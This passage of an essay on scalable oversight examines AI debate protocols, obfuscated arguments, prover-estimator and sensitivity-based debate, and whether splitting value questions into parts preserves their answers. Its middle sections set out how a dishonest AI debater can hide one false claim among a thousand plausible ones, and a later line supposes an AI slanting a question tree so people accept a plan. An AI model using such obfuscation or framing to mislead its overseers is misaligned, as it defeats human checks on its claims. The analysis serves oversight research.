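| Xu and colleagues | Facts, long texts, science questions, deceptive conversations | Answer keys and records of what the AI or the user did |
| Shi and colleagues | Facts, reasoning, fairness, unsafe plans, deception, preferred replies | Mostly answer keys, but users' recorded preferences for the replies |

Every task had a recorded answer and used concepts that some people already have. The least familiar concept was probably mirror life, one of the topics that Carro and colleagues used. Mirror life means hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary living things. Most participants probably knew little about it, but biologists do know about it, and a debater can explain it in a sentence. The experiments are therefore evidence about whether people can judge claims outside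 their own knowledge, but they don't test value questions posed in concepts that nobody has.

It would be hard to design an experiment that did. Shi and colleagues accepted only sets of questions whose recorded answers were at least 90% accurate, which excludes questions with no agreed answer. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing oversight methods on questions that experts can judge and other people can't, or on finished research projects that are too recent for the AI to know about. Both tests would show more about how far help can extend people's judgement, but no human is an expert on the tiny machines, so nobody could provide an answer key for questions about them.

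Some existing tasks involve values, such as deciding whether a household robot should refuse an instruction. The task closest to a pure value question uses 800 pairs of AI replies, and the right answer for each pair is the reply the original user preferred. On the test questions from this set, the majority answer among unassisted judges matched the user's preference 46% of the time, no better than chance. This may be partly because the judges couldn't see the earlier conversation.

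In one example, a user asks whether music can have bad effects on hormones. Both replies make the same four points, but the first ends with a question about whether they resemble what the user saw in a movie, while the second adds a generic introduction and conclusion. The user preferred the first reply, and so did all three people who judged without help. For three other people, Gemini had split the question of which reply was better into smaller questions and answered them. Its answers were that the user's message didn't mention a movie, that the first reply therefore contained an irrelevant reference, and that the second reply was better. All three chose the second reply. The message on the screen didn't mention a movie, but the user had presumably brought it up earlier, which would make the reference relevant.

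## Can a false step be found in a long argument?

Even people who could judge any leaf correctly couldn't judge a million of them, so to find a false step in a large tree they need someone to tell them where to look. In debate, the opposing AI does this. In the early theory, this AI had unlimited computing power and could always find a false step if there was one, but a real debater may know that an argument is wrong without knowing which step is false.

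### How to hide a flaw from everyone

Cross-examination didn't solve this problem in the physics debates. Barnes and Christiano report in *Debate update* that a dishonest debater could often build what they call an obfuscated argument, which has many plausible steps, a few of them false, when neither debater can tell which. The honest debater could say only that each step had a small chance of being wrong. A reader who studied one of these debates, about a ball attached to a pole, noticed that the honest debater had doubted every part equally, as anyone would who knew only that the conclusion was false.

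The dishonest debater picks a subclaim that supports their answer and sounds like something an honest debater would say. The subclaim should probably be true if the answer is right, and have about a 50% chance of being true if it is wrong. They then argue for the subclaim in the same way, and repeat the process. After many rounds, they are either defending something true or have made enough false assumptions to support almost any conclusion.

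A version in formal logic shows why this works. Alice wants to defend a false claim, F. She picks a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, and claims two things:

1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

If A is true, the second claim is false. If A is false, the first claim is false and the second is true, because logicians count an "if" statement as true whenever its condition is false. So exactly one of the claims is false, and nobody can tell which without knowing whether A is true.

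Alice can split each claim again. To defend A, she picks another even-odds statement, B, and makes two claims. The first is that B implies A, and the second is that if B implies A, then A is true. If A is true, both claims are true. If A is false, exactly one is false, and which one depends on B. Each round of splitting doubles the number of claims but leaves only one false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and a judge who checks one at random has less than a 0.1% chance of picking the false one.

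### What the judge sees

An honest debater may also need a long argument that a single error would ruin. The dishonest debater can then say that it must contain a mistake, though they don't know where. Whether the long argument is honest or dishonest, the judge sees a complicated argument that one debater trusts and the other doesn't. Every step the judge checks in an honest argument is correct, but so is almost every step in a dishonest one. If Alice has made 1,024 claims and one is false, a judge who checks 20 of them will find nothing wrong 98% of the time.

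Barnes and Christiano wrote out parts of two honest arguments for comparison. Each had about 30 claims before they had expanded half the tree. At the leaves, the debaters' estimates differed by at most about four percentage points, roughly 100% against 96%. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too demanding.

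They expect amplification to have the same problem. A tree of questions can include some that the AI assistants don't know how to answer, and the overseer can't always tell such a tree from a good one without unpacking all of it.

### A number nobody can factor

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with a debate about whether RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a challenge to code-breakers, is prime. Bob, who is honest, runs a fast test that shows it isn't, and he can prove the test is reliable. Alice picks a number X and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false. But if he could always tell which, he could keep halving the range until he found a factor, and nobody knows how to do that for a number this large.

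RSA-2048 remained unfactored on 1 December 2026, according to the monitoring site *Is RSA broken?* (2026). The public record is an 896-bit number, which Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, reports factoring with the AI model Claude in September. *Is RSA broken?* estimates that RSA-2048 would be about 35 billion times harder to factor by the same method. Rumours spread in late November that an AI had broken RSA-2048, but a cryptographer who had seen the unpublished result behind them said it was about something else (EconoTimes, *Kobeissi Says Anthropic Cryptography Result Does Not Concern RSA*, 2026).

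Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would defeat debate. Bob could tell the judge that proofs about prime numbers are easy to check and factors are hard to find, so Alice should be able to show any mistake in his proof. The physics arguments were more worrying because the honest and dishonest ones looked alike.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explores a way to expose Alice. Bob multiplies two primes he has chosen and asks a fresh copy of Alice whether the product has a factor in some range. He knows the answer, so if she confidently gives a wrong one, he has shown that she claims knowledge she lacks. For this to work, Bob must make problems whose answers he knows and that Alice can't tell apart from the real one. For some problems in cryptography, making an example with a known answer is as hard as solving one. The same could be true of the tiny machines, since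 Bob would need a realistic case in which he already knew whether people were in control.

### Why the expert's argument is shorter

Barnes and Christiano trace the problem to the different concepts that experts and laypeople use. An expert can reasonably be 90% confident in the answers to many questions, but can justify that confidence for far fewer of them if the argument must be written in a reasonable time and a layperson must be able to check each step.

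An expert's concepts keep the argument short. A physicist who knows that energy is conserved can use one line to answer a question that would otherwise require following every force on every object. Without such concepts, the argument can become so long that even the physicist couldn't find a mistake in it. The physicist may also trust an approach because it has worked on hundreds of earlier problems, which is hard to prove to someone who hasn't solved them.

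The same can happen to an AI. Suppose its reasoning takes 1,000 steps in its own concepts, and each of these takes 1,000 steps to explain in human terms. The full explanation then has a million steps. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes a debate designed to avoid writing all of them. Bob points to one of the AI's 1,000 steps, Alice explains only that one, and Bob then points to a false step in her explanation. They write about 2,000 steps in total. But if Bob can't tell which of the first 1,000 is false, Alice has to explain every one of them, which again takes a million steps.

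An AI could therefore be right about the tiny machines, for reasons that are short in its own terms, and still be unable to check the version people can follow. It might also have no argument to offer. Barnes cites Christiano's example of a model that learns to translate between two languages without ever seeing a translation. The model may translate a sentence correctly because of patterns in a huge amount of text, which it can't present as a chain of reasons.

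### What limited debaters can guarantee

If the debaters have unlimited computing power, debate can settle any problem in PSPACE, or in NEXP if they can cross-examine each other. If the debaters are limited to polynomial-time computation, Barnes and Christiano conclude that the judge can trust only answers to problems in MA, a much smaller class.

MA stands for Merlin–Arthur. Merlin, who is powerful but might lie, writes a proof of polynomial length. Arthur checks it in polynomial time and may toss coins to decide what to check, as long as his chance of error stays small. MA is therefore roughly NP with random checks allowed. The drop is so large because a limited debater can reliably find a false step only in an argument it can go through in full, so the debaters must be able to write down the whole argument.

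Debate can still save people a lot of work, as it did with the million-gate circuit, where the judge read only the gate that Bob chose and its inputs. But the judge loses any assurance about arguments too long for the AIs themselves to work through. This could rule out many arguments in a superhuman ontology, because translating even a short one into human terms may make it enormous.

### Giving odds instead of finding the flaw

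Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, announced a protocol in which Bob no longer has to find the flaw. He only has to say how likely each part is to be true. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give a corrected version, which works like this:

1. Alice, the prover, states her answer and splits it into subclaims.
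2. Bob, the estimator, gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on each other.
3. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low.
4. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim until they reach one that a person can judge.

In each round, a program compares Bob's new probabilities with the one he gave before. Alice earns points if they are inconsistent in the direction she predicted, with more points for a larger gap. The stakes rise each round, so Bob can't gain by lying early and telling the truth later.

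Suppose Alice defends a false claim with ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob says that each subclaim is 90% likely to be true but that at least one is false. The one Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If she hides the flaw in the same way in the next round, his estimate will be off by about one point. She gains almost nothing, even though Bob never finds the flaw.

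However, a dishonest Bob can give the same answer when all ten subclaims are true. He is then completely wrong about the main claim but only 10 points off on each subclaim, so an honest Alice can't earn much either. To prevent this, the protocol requires her argument to be stable, meaning that if each sub-answer has at most a small probability ε of being wrong, the main answer has at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong, where ρ is a fixed number. If the main claim requires all ten subclaims to be true, ρ is 10.

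An argument from many separate pieces of evidence can do much better. If two thirds of the studies of a drug show that it works, and Bob insists that most of them don't, he must be off by at least 25 points on at least one study, which Alice can point to. This argument has a ρ of 4.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues stress that the protocol needs stability to be useful, but not to be safe. If Alice has no stable argument for a true claim, the protocol rejects the claim. If she lies, Bob can keep her reward low on average, whether or not her argument is stable. But he needs more computing power than she does. In the proof, the factor grows very quickly with the number of subclaims and reaches 2³⁰, or about a billion, for ten of them, so a claim can be split into only a few subclaims at a time.

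### Does this solve the original problem?

Barnes was impressed by the mathematics, but in a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's announcement, she said it shouldn't change anyone's mind much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She had never doubted that a judge could avoid being fooled by rejecting every argument that might hide a flaw. The difficulty was accepting good arguments that look like bad ones. She doesn't think the protocol solves the examples she and Christiano started with, and it helps little with proofs in which every step has to be correct.

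She sees two other reasons for hope. The first is that obfuscated arguments might be rare in practice, perhaps because they are hard to build for most claims, or because honest debaters can usually find a stable argument if they look for independent lines of evidence. She thinks the debaters in her own experiments may not have looked hard enough. The second is that someone might design a protocol that detects when the debaters understand an argument well enough that they would have noticed a flaw.

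Irving agreed with her and added that later debate experiments had been too small to detect the problem. So there is little evidence about how often it would arise with today's models. He also pointed out that the theory assumes two similar debaters. If Alice knew much more than Bob, she could steer the debate towards claims that he couldn't assess.

Brown-Cohen and Irving use a majority-vote construction that goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann to show that stable arguments exist whenever there is enough independent evidence. But the judge needs some reason to think the evidence is independent.

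### How much depends on each answer

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* uses a simpler protocol without Bob's probabilities. Alice splits her claim into q subclaims and says which are true. Bob then works out how easily a few wrong answers could change the result. If the result is more sensitive than the rules allow, Alice loses at once. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, and they continue with that one. After d rounds, a person judges the last subclaim, and Alice wins if she was right about it.

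The measure of sensitivity is called fractional block sensitivity. To calculate it, Bob gives each subclaim a weight. Whenever changing some set of answers would change the result, the weights in that set must add up to at least 1. The sensitivity, ρ, is the smallest total weight that meets this condition. Bob then picks one subclaim at random, with probability proportional to its weight. If Alice's main claim is false, her false answers must form one of those sets, so his chance of picking a false answer is at least 1/ρ.

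For example, suppose a claim is true if most of 99 subclaims are true, and Alice says that 66 are. If she is wrong about the main claim, at most 49 subclaims are true, so at least 17 of her 66 are false. Bob can give each of the 66 a weight of 1/17, for a total of 66/17, or about 3.9. Checking one of the 66 at random has at least a 17/66 chance, or about 1 in 4, of finding a false one. If Alice says only 50 are true, a single false one would overturn the majority, and Bob might have to check all 50.

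| Rule | What Alice says | Errors that could change the result | Sensitivity | Chance that one check finds an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most must be true | 66 of 99 are true | 17 | 3.9 | 26% |
| Most must be true | 50 of 99 are true | 1 | 50 | 2% |
| All must be true | 99 of 99 are true | 1 | 99 | 1% |
| An odd number must be true (parity) | Any number are true | 1 | 99 | 1% |

The last two rules have a sensitivity of q, the highest possible, because any one error changes the result. Every subclaim therefore needs a weight of 1, and the weights add up to q.

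Bob only has to understand how the argument fits together, and doesn't need to know which of Alice's answers are false. This could help when the subclaims involve concepts he can't assess. People still have to confirm that the subclaims settle the main claim, and judge the last subclaim correctly. The new protocol has a stronger guarantee than prover-estimator debate because its guarantee holds for each question, not only on average. But it handles the same class of problems, and an honest Alice still loses if all her arguments are too sensitive.

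### The cost of checking a whole tree

With five levels and 99 subclaims at each split, a full tree has 99⁵ leaves, or about 9.5 billion. If the sensitivity is 4 at every split, one debate has at least a 1 in 1,024 (4⁵) chance of catching a lie. About 3,100 debates, each ending with a single human judgement, would be enough to catch it 95% of the time. That is a lot of judgements for one question, but about three million times fewer than checking every leaf would take.

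If all 99 subclaims must be true at each split, the sensitivity is 99 and the saving disappears. Even the prime-counting debate has a strict rule like this, and it is quick only because Bob can count primes, so he always knows which half is wrong. If he had to guess, he would find an error in a range of a billion numbers about once in a billion debates.

Sensitivity also determines how much harm people's own mistakes can do. The definition of stability implies that if each leaf answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the root answer is wrong with probability at most ρᵈ × ε. With a sensitivity of 4 and five levels, an error rate of 1 in 10,000 at the leaves could become about 10% at the root. At 1 in 1,000, the bound exceeds 100%, so it guarantees nothing. These figures describe the worst case, in which errors occur together where they do the most damage. Independent errors would usually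 cancel out under majority rule, but judges who share a blind spot could come closer to the worst case.

### Why a cleverer debate wouldn't help

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* also proves that no other protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box it can only question. If every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ, being right 95% of the time takes at least 0.9 × ρᵈ human judgements. For the tree with a sensitivity of 4 and five levels, that is about 920. The result holds even if the person checking can see the whole tree, has help from an honest Bob and can question Alice at length.

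The idea behind the proof is easiest to see when a claim is split once, into 99 subclaims that must all be true for the claim to be true. Suppose they are all true, and a checker has time to ask a human judge about only ten of them. However the checker chooses, at least one subclaim is picked no more than about 10% of the time. Now suppose instead that only this subclaim is false. The claim is then false, but at least about 90% of the time the checker gets the same answers as before and gives the same verdict, so it must often be wrong in one of the two cases.

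This difficulty can be avoided if we know something about how people's answers relate to each other. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) study checks that involve one AI and no opponent. They show that spot checks are enough when the result would survive a small share of wrong answers. They also show that even when it would not, a single question to the judge can be enough if the judge's answers follow a simple enough mathematical formula and the AI has limited computing power.

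A formula can make a lie easier to catch. Suppose people's ratings of a harm rise in a straight line as exposure increases. To lie about one rating, Alice would have to claim a different line, which could match the true one at no more than one point, so checking almost any point would expose her. It isn't clear that human judgement has any comparable structure. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* considers it implausible that similar methods from classical theory would carry over, because someone would essentially have to "read the code" behind human judgement. The paper leaves open whether a weaker kind of structure could help.

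People's moral judgements have some regularities, since people tend to treat similar cases alike. But the overseer of the tiny machines would need to know which cases are similar in the respects that matter, and perhaps only the AI has concepts for those respects.

### Value questions that turn on many facts

Some value questions depend on the overall balance of many considerations. If 66 of 99 equally important effects of a plan are good, a few mistakes won't change the verdict and random checks work well. Close calls need many more checks. With 55 good effects, the sensitivity is about 9, and five levels of such splits would take about 65,000 debates to have a fair chance of catching a lie. With 50 good effects, it would take about 300 million. The difficulty of close calls may not matter much if two options are almost equally good, since choosing the worse one then does little harm.

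It matters more when one bad fact is enough to make a plan unacceptable. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives the example of Robert Moses, who held no elected office but drafted laws for New York State. A few phrases in those laws gave him enormous power, and the politicians who voted for the laws didn't notice. The claim that a law gives nobody dangerous power is true only if it is true of every clause, so for a law with 500 clauses, the claim has a sensitivity of 500. The tiny machines raise the same problem, because people might lose control in thousands of ways, and the plan is safe only if it rules out all of them.

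Under a rule like this, it is much easier to prove that a plan is bad than that it is good. Someone who has found the dangerous clause can show it to the judge, who needs to check only that clause, so a "no" has a sensitivity of 1. If Bob suspects there is a dangerous clause but can't find it, prover-estimator debate would reject the plan. That is the safer mistake as long as doing without the plan is tolerable, but rejecting a treatment for a deadly disease, for example, would also lead to deaths. Under the parity rule, neither verdict is easy to prove, since changing any one fact can reverse it.

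Chen and colleagues suggest making judgements more robust by rephrasing questions or asking several people and taking the majority answer. This helps with careless mistakes, but it doesn't make a dangerous clause easier to find. Suppose nine people assess each of 99 clauses. To misreport the verdict on one clause, Alice may have to falsify only five of the 891 answers, so a random check has about a 0.6% chance of finding a false one. With one person per clause, the chance would be 1%.

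It might help more to ask a question that Alice could answer by pointing to many separate signs that the machines haven't taken control, instead of going through every way they could. These signs might include trials in different places, or comparisons between people who live among the machines and people who don't. If most of the signs would probably look different if people had lost control, the argument could survive a few errors. But the signs have to be independent, which is hard to judge for an overseer who has no concept of what the machines are doing. For example, if the machines biased only choices that already looked random, every trial that measured whether people's orders took effect would miss it.

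## Does splitting a value question preserve its answer?

The answer to the root question can be wrong even if people answer every leaf question about the tiny machines correctly and someone finds every false step. This can happen if the parts don't determine the value of the whole. The same problem arises with ordinary things such as friendship and vaccines, and philosophers and economists have studied it for more than a century.

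### When values can be added

The simplest aggregation rule is addition. Value is additively separable if the value of a whole equals the sum of values that people assign to its features one at a time:

v(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = v₁(x₁) + v₂(x₂) + … + vₙ(xₙ)

Someone looking for a flat might score the rent, the commute and the size separately, then take the flat with the highest total. Each leaf judge would need to know about only one feature.

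Whether such scores exist depends on the person's preferences. A group of features is preferentially independent of the rest if the person ranks combinations within the group the same way whatever the other features are. Suppose someone choosing a flat prefers a 20-minute commute at €900 a month to a 40-minute commute at €700. If they have the same preference for small and large flats, and the same is true for every other pair of rent and commute combinations, then rent and commute are preferentially independent of size. Suppose instead that they would work from home in a large flat, so the shorter commute is worth the extra €200 only if the flat is small. Then no separate score for the commute can be right for both sizes.

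In 1960 the economist Gérard Debreu proved that a sum of separate scores can reproduce all of a person's preferences if at least three features matter and every group of features is preferentially independent of the others. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa built a practical method on this idea in a 1976 textbook, and analysts still use the method for decisions about water and energy. The theorem also requires that preferences be consistent and not jump when a feature changes slightly. If the features are yes-or-no, or if there are only two, independence is still necessary for a sum to work but no longer sufficient.

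Checking for independence requires some of the work that decomposition was meant to avoid. A person has to consider the size of the flat to say that a preference between commutes holds whatever the size. A leaf judge who sees only the commute can't do this, so somebody who sees the features together has to do it first. In the tiny-machines tree, one branch covers whether people could stop the machines and another covers whether people's thinking would stay their own. These questions aren't independent, because the power to stop the machines is worth a lot to people who think for themselves but very little if the machines decide whether anyone wants to use it.

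### A friend who may not exist

Consider two features of a person's life: whether they believe they have a friend, and whether the friend is real. Suppose someone who has thought carefully about all four combinations assigns each combination the value in the middle column.

| Situation | Value | Closest sum |
|---|---|---|
| Belief and a real friend | 10 | 6.75 |
| A real friend, but no belief | 1 | 4.25 |
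| Neither | 0 | −3.25 |
| Belief, but no real friend | −4 | −0.75 |

If these values were sums of separate scores for each feature, the first and third would add up to the same total as the second and fourth, because each pair includes every feature once present and once absent. But the first pair adds up to 10 + 0 = 10 and the second to 1 − 4 = −3, and no choice of scores can close that 13-point gap. The sums in the last column come as close as possible, but each is still off by 3.25. They also rank an imaginary friend above no friend, so a planner who relied on them would give lonely people imaginary friends and leave each of them 4 points worse off.

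Sometimes a change of scale makes values additive. If one feature doubles the value of a life and another triples it, lives with neither feature, only the first, only the second, and both might have values of 1, 2, 3 and 6. These values aren't sums of a separate score for each feature, but their logarithms are, and the logarithms put the four lives in the same order. Rescaling can't work here, because belief makes life better if the friend is real (10 against 1) and worse if not (−4 against 0). This violates preferential independence, so no sum of separate scores can rank the lives correctly.

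Judges who see one feature each could all answer correctly and still mislead the overseer. A life with both features has a value of 10. If the leaf questions are about how good each feature would be on its own, the correct answers are −4 and 1, which sum to −3. If they are about what each feature would add to a life that already has the other, the correct answers are 9 and 14, which sum to 23.

The repair is to add a term for the combination. Let B be 1 if the person believes they have a friend and 0 if not, and let R be 1 if the friend is real and 0 if not. Then

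v = −4B + R + 13BR

gives the right value in all four cases. To find the 13, someone has to judge the two features together.

Judging every combination of features takes much longer as the number of features grows. Twenty yes-or-no features have 1,048,576 combinations, and a judge who spent a minute on each would need two years, working nonstop. Far fewer judgements are needed if most features don't affect each other. If the 20 features form ten independent pairs, people can judge the four combinations within each pair and add the results, which takes 40 judgements. If any two features might interact, but never three at once, 211 judgements are enough.

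The saving depends on knowing which features belong together. There are about 655 million ways to divide 20 features into pairs. If the division is wrong, people will never judge the combinations that could reveal the mistake. Anyone who knows what friendship is will think of pairing the belief with the reality, but an overseer who doesn't know what the tiny machines are has much less basis for choosing the pairs.

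### Organic unities

The philosopher G. E. Moore gave the classic account of such cases in *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the first chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903). He called a whole "organic" if its value differs from the sum of the values of its parts, and philosophers now call such wholes organic unities. His example is the awareness of something beautiful, which he considered very valuable. He thought that the beautiful object has little or no value if nobody is aware of it, and that awareness alone doesn't account for the rest, since being aware of other things is often worth very little.

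Moore also thought that a valuable whole might consist entirely of parts that are neither good nor bad. Judges who each saw only one part would then correctly report that their part had no value, much as no single sentence of the film review about Ruth showed that the reviewer liked the film.

Moore thought a part keeps its own value wherever it appears. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Value Theory* illustrates this with pleasure at someone else's suffering. Moore held that the pleasure is still good, but that it belongs to a whole bad enough to outweigh it. Dancy (2003), in *Are there organic unities?*, argues instead that the part's own value can change with its context. He bases this on a link between values and reasons. Dancy is a holist about reasons, meaning he thinks a fact that favours an action in one case may count for nothing, or even against it, in another.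 For example, fun is usually a reason to go on an outing, but it is no reason to torment a stranger.

Schroeder (2012), in an earlier version of the *Supplement to Value Theory*, points out that if pleasure and pain can affect each other's value, Dancy must explain why the pain makes the pleasure bad instead of the pleasure making the pain worse. Moore can avoid this question because he assigns the badness to the two together.

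The two views can agree on the value of every whole. In the friend example, Moore would add −4 for the belief, 1 for the reality and 13 for the whole they form. Dancy could say that the belief is worth 9 when the friend is real and −4 otherwise, and add 1 for the reality. Both totals are 10. On Moore's view, the leaf judges in a tree of questions can work in isolation, but whoever combines their answers has to recognize that the whole adds 13 points. On Dancy's view, the person judging the belief has to know whether the friend is real.

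Moral philosophers often try to measure the importance of a feature by comparing two cases that differ in nothing else. In an example by James Rachels, a man sets out to drown his cousin and does so. In a second case, the man sets out to do the same but finds the cousin already drowning, and watches without helping. The two men seem equally bad, so Rachels concluded that the difference between killing and letting die doesn't matter in itself, including in debates about euthanasia. Shelly Kagan's *The additive fallacy* (1988) objects that such arguments assume a feature makes the same difference everywhere, when it may make none in one pair of cases and a large one in another. Designers of a question tree would make the same mistake if they worked out a feature's weight in one test case and used it for every plan.

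### Describing the parts more finely

One reply is that these examples use the wrong parts. *On the Nature, Existence and Significance of Organic Unities*, which casts doubt on Moore's principle, discusses what should count as a part. In the friend example, the parts could be a friendship the person knows about (worth 10), an unnoticed friend (worth 1) and an imaginary friend (worth −4). A person has at most one of these, so addition works again.

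Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, shows that a repair of this kind is almost always available. He treats the parts of a statement as the weaker statements that follow from it. To say which of the four situations a person is in, for example, is to rule out the other three, so its smallest parts are three statements that each rule out one situation. The following values make the sums come out right:

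| Situation that the part rules out | Value of the part |
|---|---|
| Belief and a real friend | −7⅔ |
| A real friend, but no belief | 1⅓ |
| Neither | 2⅓ |
| Belief, but no real friend | 6⅓ |

Someone who has a real friend, and believes they do, is in none of the last three situations, so their total is 1⅓ + 2⅓ + 6⅓ = 10. The other three situations also get their original values. According to Brown, many supposed counterexamples to additivity only seem to work because their parts overlap, so they count something twice. He applies this to the Kant-inspired view that happiness makes things better if the happy person is virtuous and worse if they are vicious. That view is also compatible with addition once the parts no longer overlap.

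Nobody could have found the 6⅓ by thinking about that part, which is not having an imaginary friend, with everything else about the person's friendships left open. No life consists of only that. The number comes from equations that already contain the values of all four situations. Brown calls such parts incomplete and compares them to being red, since nothing can be red without being a particular shade of red. He concludes that additivity is unimportant for these parts because only the values of things that can exist on their own matter in practice. That may settle the philosophical dispute, but it doesn't help an overseer, who would have a tree with the right sums but with leaf questions that nobody could answer without first judging the wholes.

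### When the majority accepts every premise

Splitting a question can also change the answer when several people vote on the parts. Suppose three judges agree that a plan for the tiny machines is acceptable only if people could stop the machines and would keep thinking for themselves.

| | Could people stop the machines? | Would their thinking stay their own? | Is the plan acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
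| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Every judge is consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion, a result known as the discursive dilemma. A tree that puts the premises to a vote would approve a plan that the judges would reject in a direct vote. With three premises, if each judge rejects a different one, every premise passes by two votes to one even though all three judges think the plan is unacceptable.

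A better voting rule can't remove the problem entirely. Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that no rule that treats all judges alike and all statements alike can guarantee complete and consistent answers whatever the judges believe.

If the premises have right answers, we can compare the two ways of voting. Suppose each judge is right about each premise 70% of the time, and all errors are independent. When both premises are true, a vote on the premises approves the plan 61% of the time, compared with 49% for a vote on the conclusion. When only one premise is true, a vote on the premises wrongly approves the plan 17% of the time, compared with 11% for a vote on the conclusion. Splitting the question therefore makes the judges more likely to approve a good plan, but also more likely to approve a bad one.

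When the judges differ about values instead, no such calculation can show which result is better. In a real tree, the conflict might also go unnoticed. Different people would answer the two premises and none would consider the whole plan, so nobody would know that most of them would have rejected it.

### Dividing an objective raises its weight

How a question is divided also affects how much weight people give each part. Decision analysts often ask people to distribute weights among objectives in a value tree. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988) gave people trees with three objectives, described by three to six attributes in total. People gave significantly more weight to the parts of the tree that had more detail, an effect called the splitting bias. The bias appeared with several weighting methods, though it was somewhat weaker when the researchers inferred the weights from judgements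 of whole options.

*Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* offers the explanation that people start by giving every item the same weight and then don't adjust enough. Suppose someone thinks safety deserves 20% of the weight but moves only halfway from equal weights to that figure. If safety is one of three items, its weight starts at 33% and ends at 27%. If the analyst splits safety into three items, making five in total, their combined weight starts at 60% and ends at 40%.

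Marttunen, Belton and Lienert (2018), in *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?*, reviewed five experiments on the splitting bias, and all five found differences between split and unsplit objectives. In some, the bias remained even though the researchers had told people to avoid it. In one of these, reported in *The threat of weighting biases in environmental decision analysis*, Hämäläinen and Alaja (2008) worked with students and local residents on a real decision about regulating a lake and river system.

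*Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees* (2001) reports that dividing an attribute can lower its weight as well as raise it. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998), in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, warn that averages over large groups tend towards equal weights and don't describe what individuals do.

Analysts can hide the detailed objectives until people have set weights for the main ones. But each main objective's weight is then divided among the detailed objectives in its branch, so those in a large branch tend to get less weight each than those in a small one. Marttunen and colleagues found signs of this in real projects. They examined 61 environmental and energy decisions, with 3 to 51 lowest-level objectives each, and only five of the objective trees had branches of equal size.

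Splitting affects choices as well as weights. In *Event-Splitting in Choice under Risk*, Guhling and Römeis (2026) asked 400 people to choose between gambles for real money. For example, one gamble might offer a 40% chance of 20, and the other a 60% chance of 15. People saw every outcome and probability in a table. Showing the event that favoured the safer gamble as two columns instead of one raised the share of people who chose that gamble by about 19.5 percentage points, although neither gamble had changed. A second split added another 6 or 7 points. Moving one of the pieces to the far right of the table reduced the effect by about 9 points.

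The analyst's choice of reference point also affects the weights people give to different features. In *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026) had 336 people make trade-offs between features of apartments. The resulting weights depended on whether people compared the other features with the most important one or the least important one. Using both as reference points reduced the bias.

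The extra weight is sometimes justified. Someone who sees "safety" divided into fires, floods and poisoning may remember dangers they had forgotten, and have good reason to care more about safety. As Marttunen and colleagues point out, when two methods give different weights, nobody can know which set best reflects what the person really thinks. So there may be no settled answer for the tree to preserve. But whoever designs the tree can influence the verdict. An AI that wanted people to accept the tiny machines could ask one question about control and ten about health, all of them reasonable.

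### When splitting improves an estimate

Factual estimates are easier to study because researchers can look up the answer. In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) asked 280 people about ten quantities. Some people estimated each quantity directly, while others estimated several factors that the researchers then multiplied. The table gives the typical error for six of the ten quantities as a ratio, where 2 means an estimate was twice or half the true figure.

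| Quantity | Direct estimate | Split estimate |
|---|---|---|
| US car accidents in a year | 93 | 1.9 |
| World wheat harvest in bushels | 46 | 6.9 |
| Area of the US in square miles | 34 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 7.8 | 11 |
| Bank failures in 1993 | 10 | 20 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US in a year | 4.9 | 47 |

Splitting improved the estimates for five of the six quantities that had seven or more digits, but worsened them for three of the four smaller ones. People have little feeling for a number like 24 million accidents, and can do better with smaller numbers that they understand. But splitting the question about immigrants gave people parts just as uncertain as the whole. Multiplying also compounds errors in the same direction, so two estimates that are each 20% too high give a product 44% too high.

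There have been few controlled tests of this kind. *The Evidence for Question Decomposition is Weak* quotes a 2006 review that found only a handful in the previous 25 years. According to the review, splitting can reduce accuracy when the parts are less familiar than the whole, or when there are so many that people get tired. In *Decomposed Versus Holistic Estimates of Effort Required for Software Writing Tasks* (1997), programming students estimated how long a project would take, with a range of possible times. Their ranges were overconfident, as almost half of the actual times fell in the most extreme 1% at one end or the other. Estimating each subtask separately didn't make the ranges any more realistic.

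These results give reasons both for and against splitting value questions. People know friendship as a whole much better than they know the separate worth of believing in a friend, so splitting that question replaces a familiar judgement with unfamiliar ones. They have no reliable feeling for a world full of tiny machines, and splitting helped most in cases like this, but it helped because people already understood the parts.

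People's judgements of whole options often don't follow a sum. Birnbaum (2021), in *Multiattribute judgment*, asked people how likely they were to accept a COVID-19 vaccine, given its price, risks and effectiveness. Their answers ruled out both addition and averaging with fixed weights, but fitted a model in which an attribute's weight depends on how it compares with the others. An additive tree would therefore misrepresent what these people wanted, unless they had some reason to trust the sum over their own judgement.

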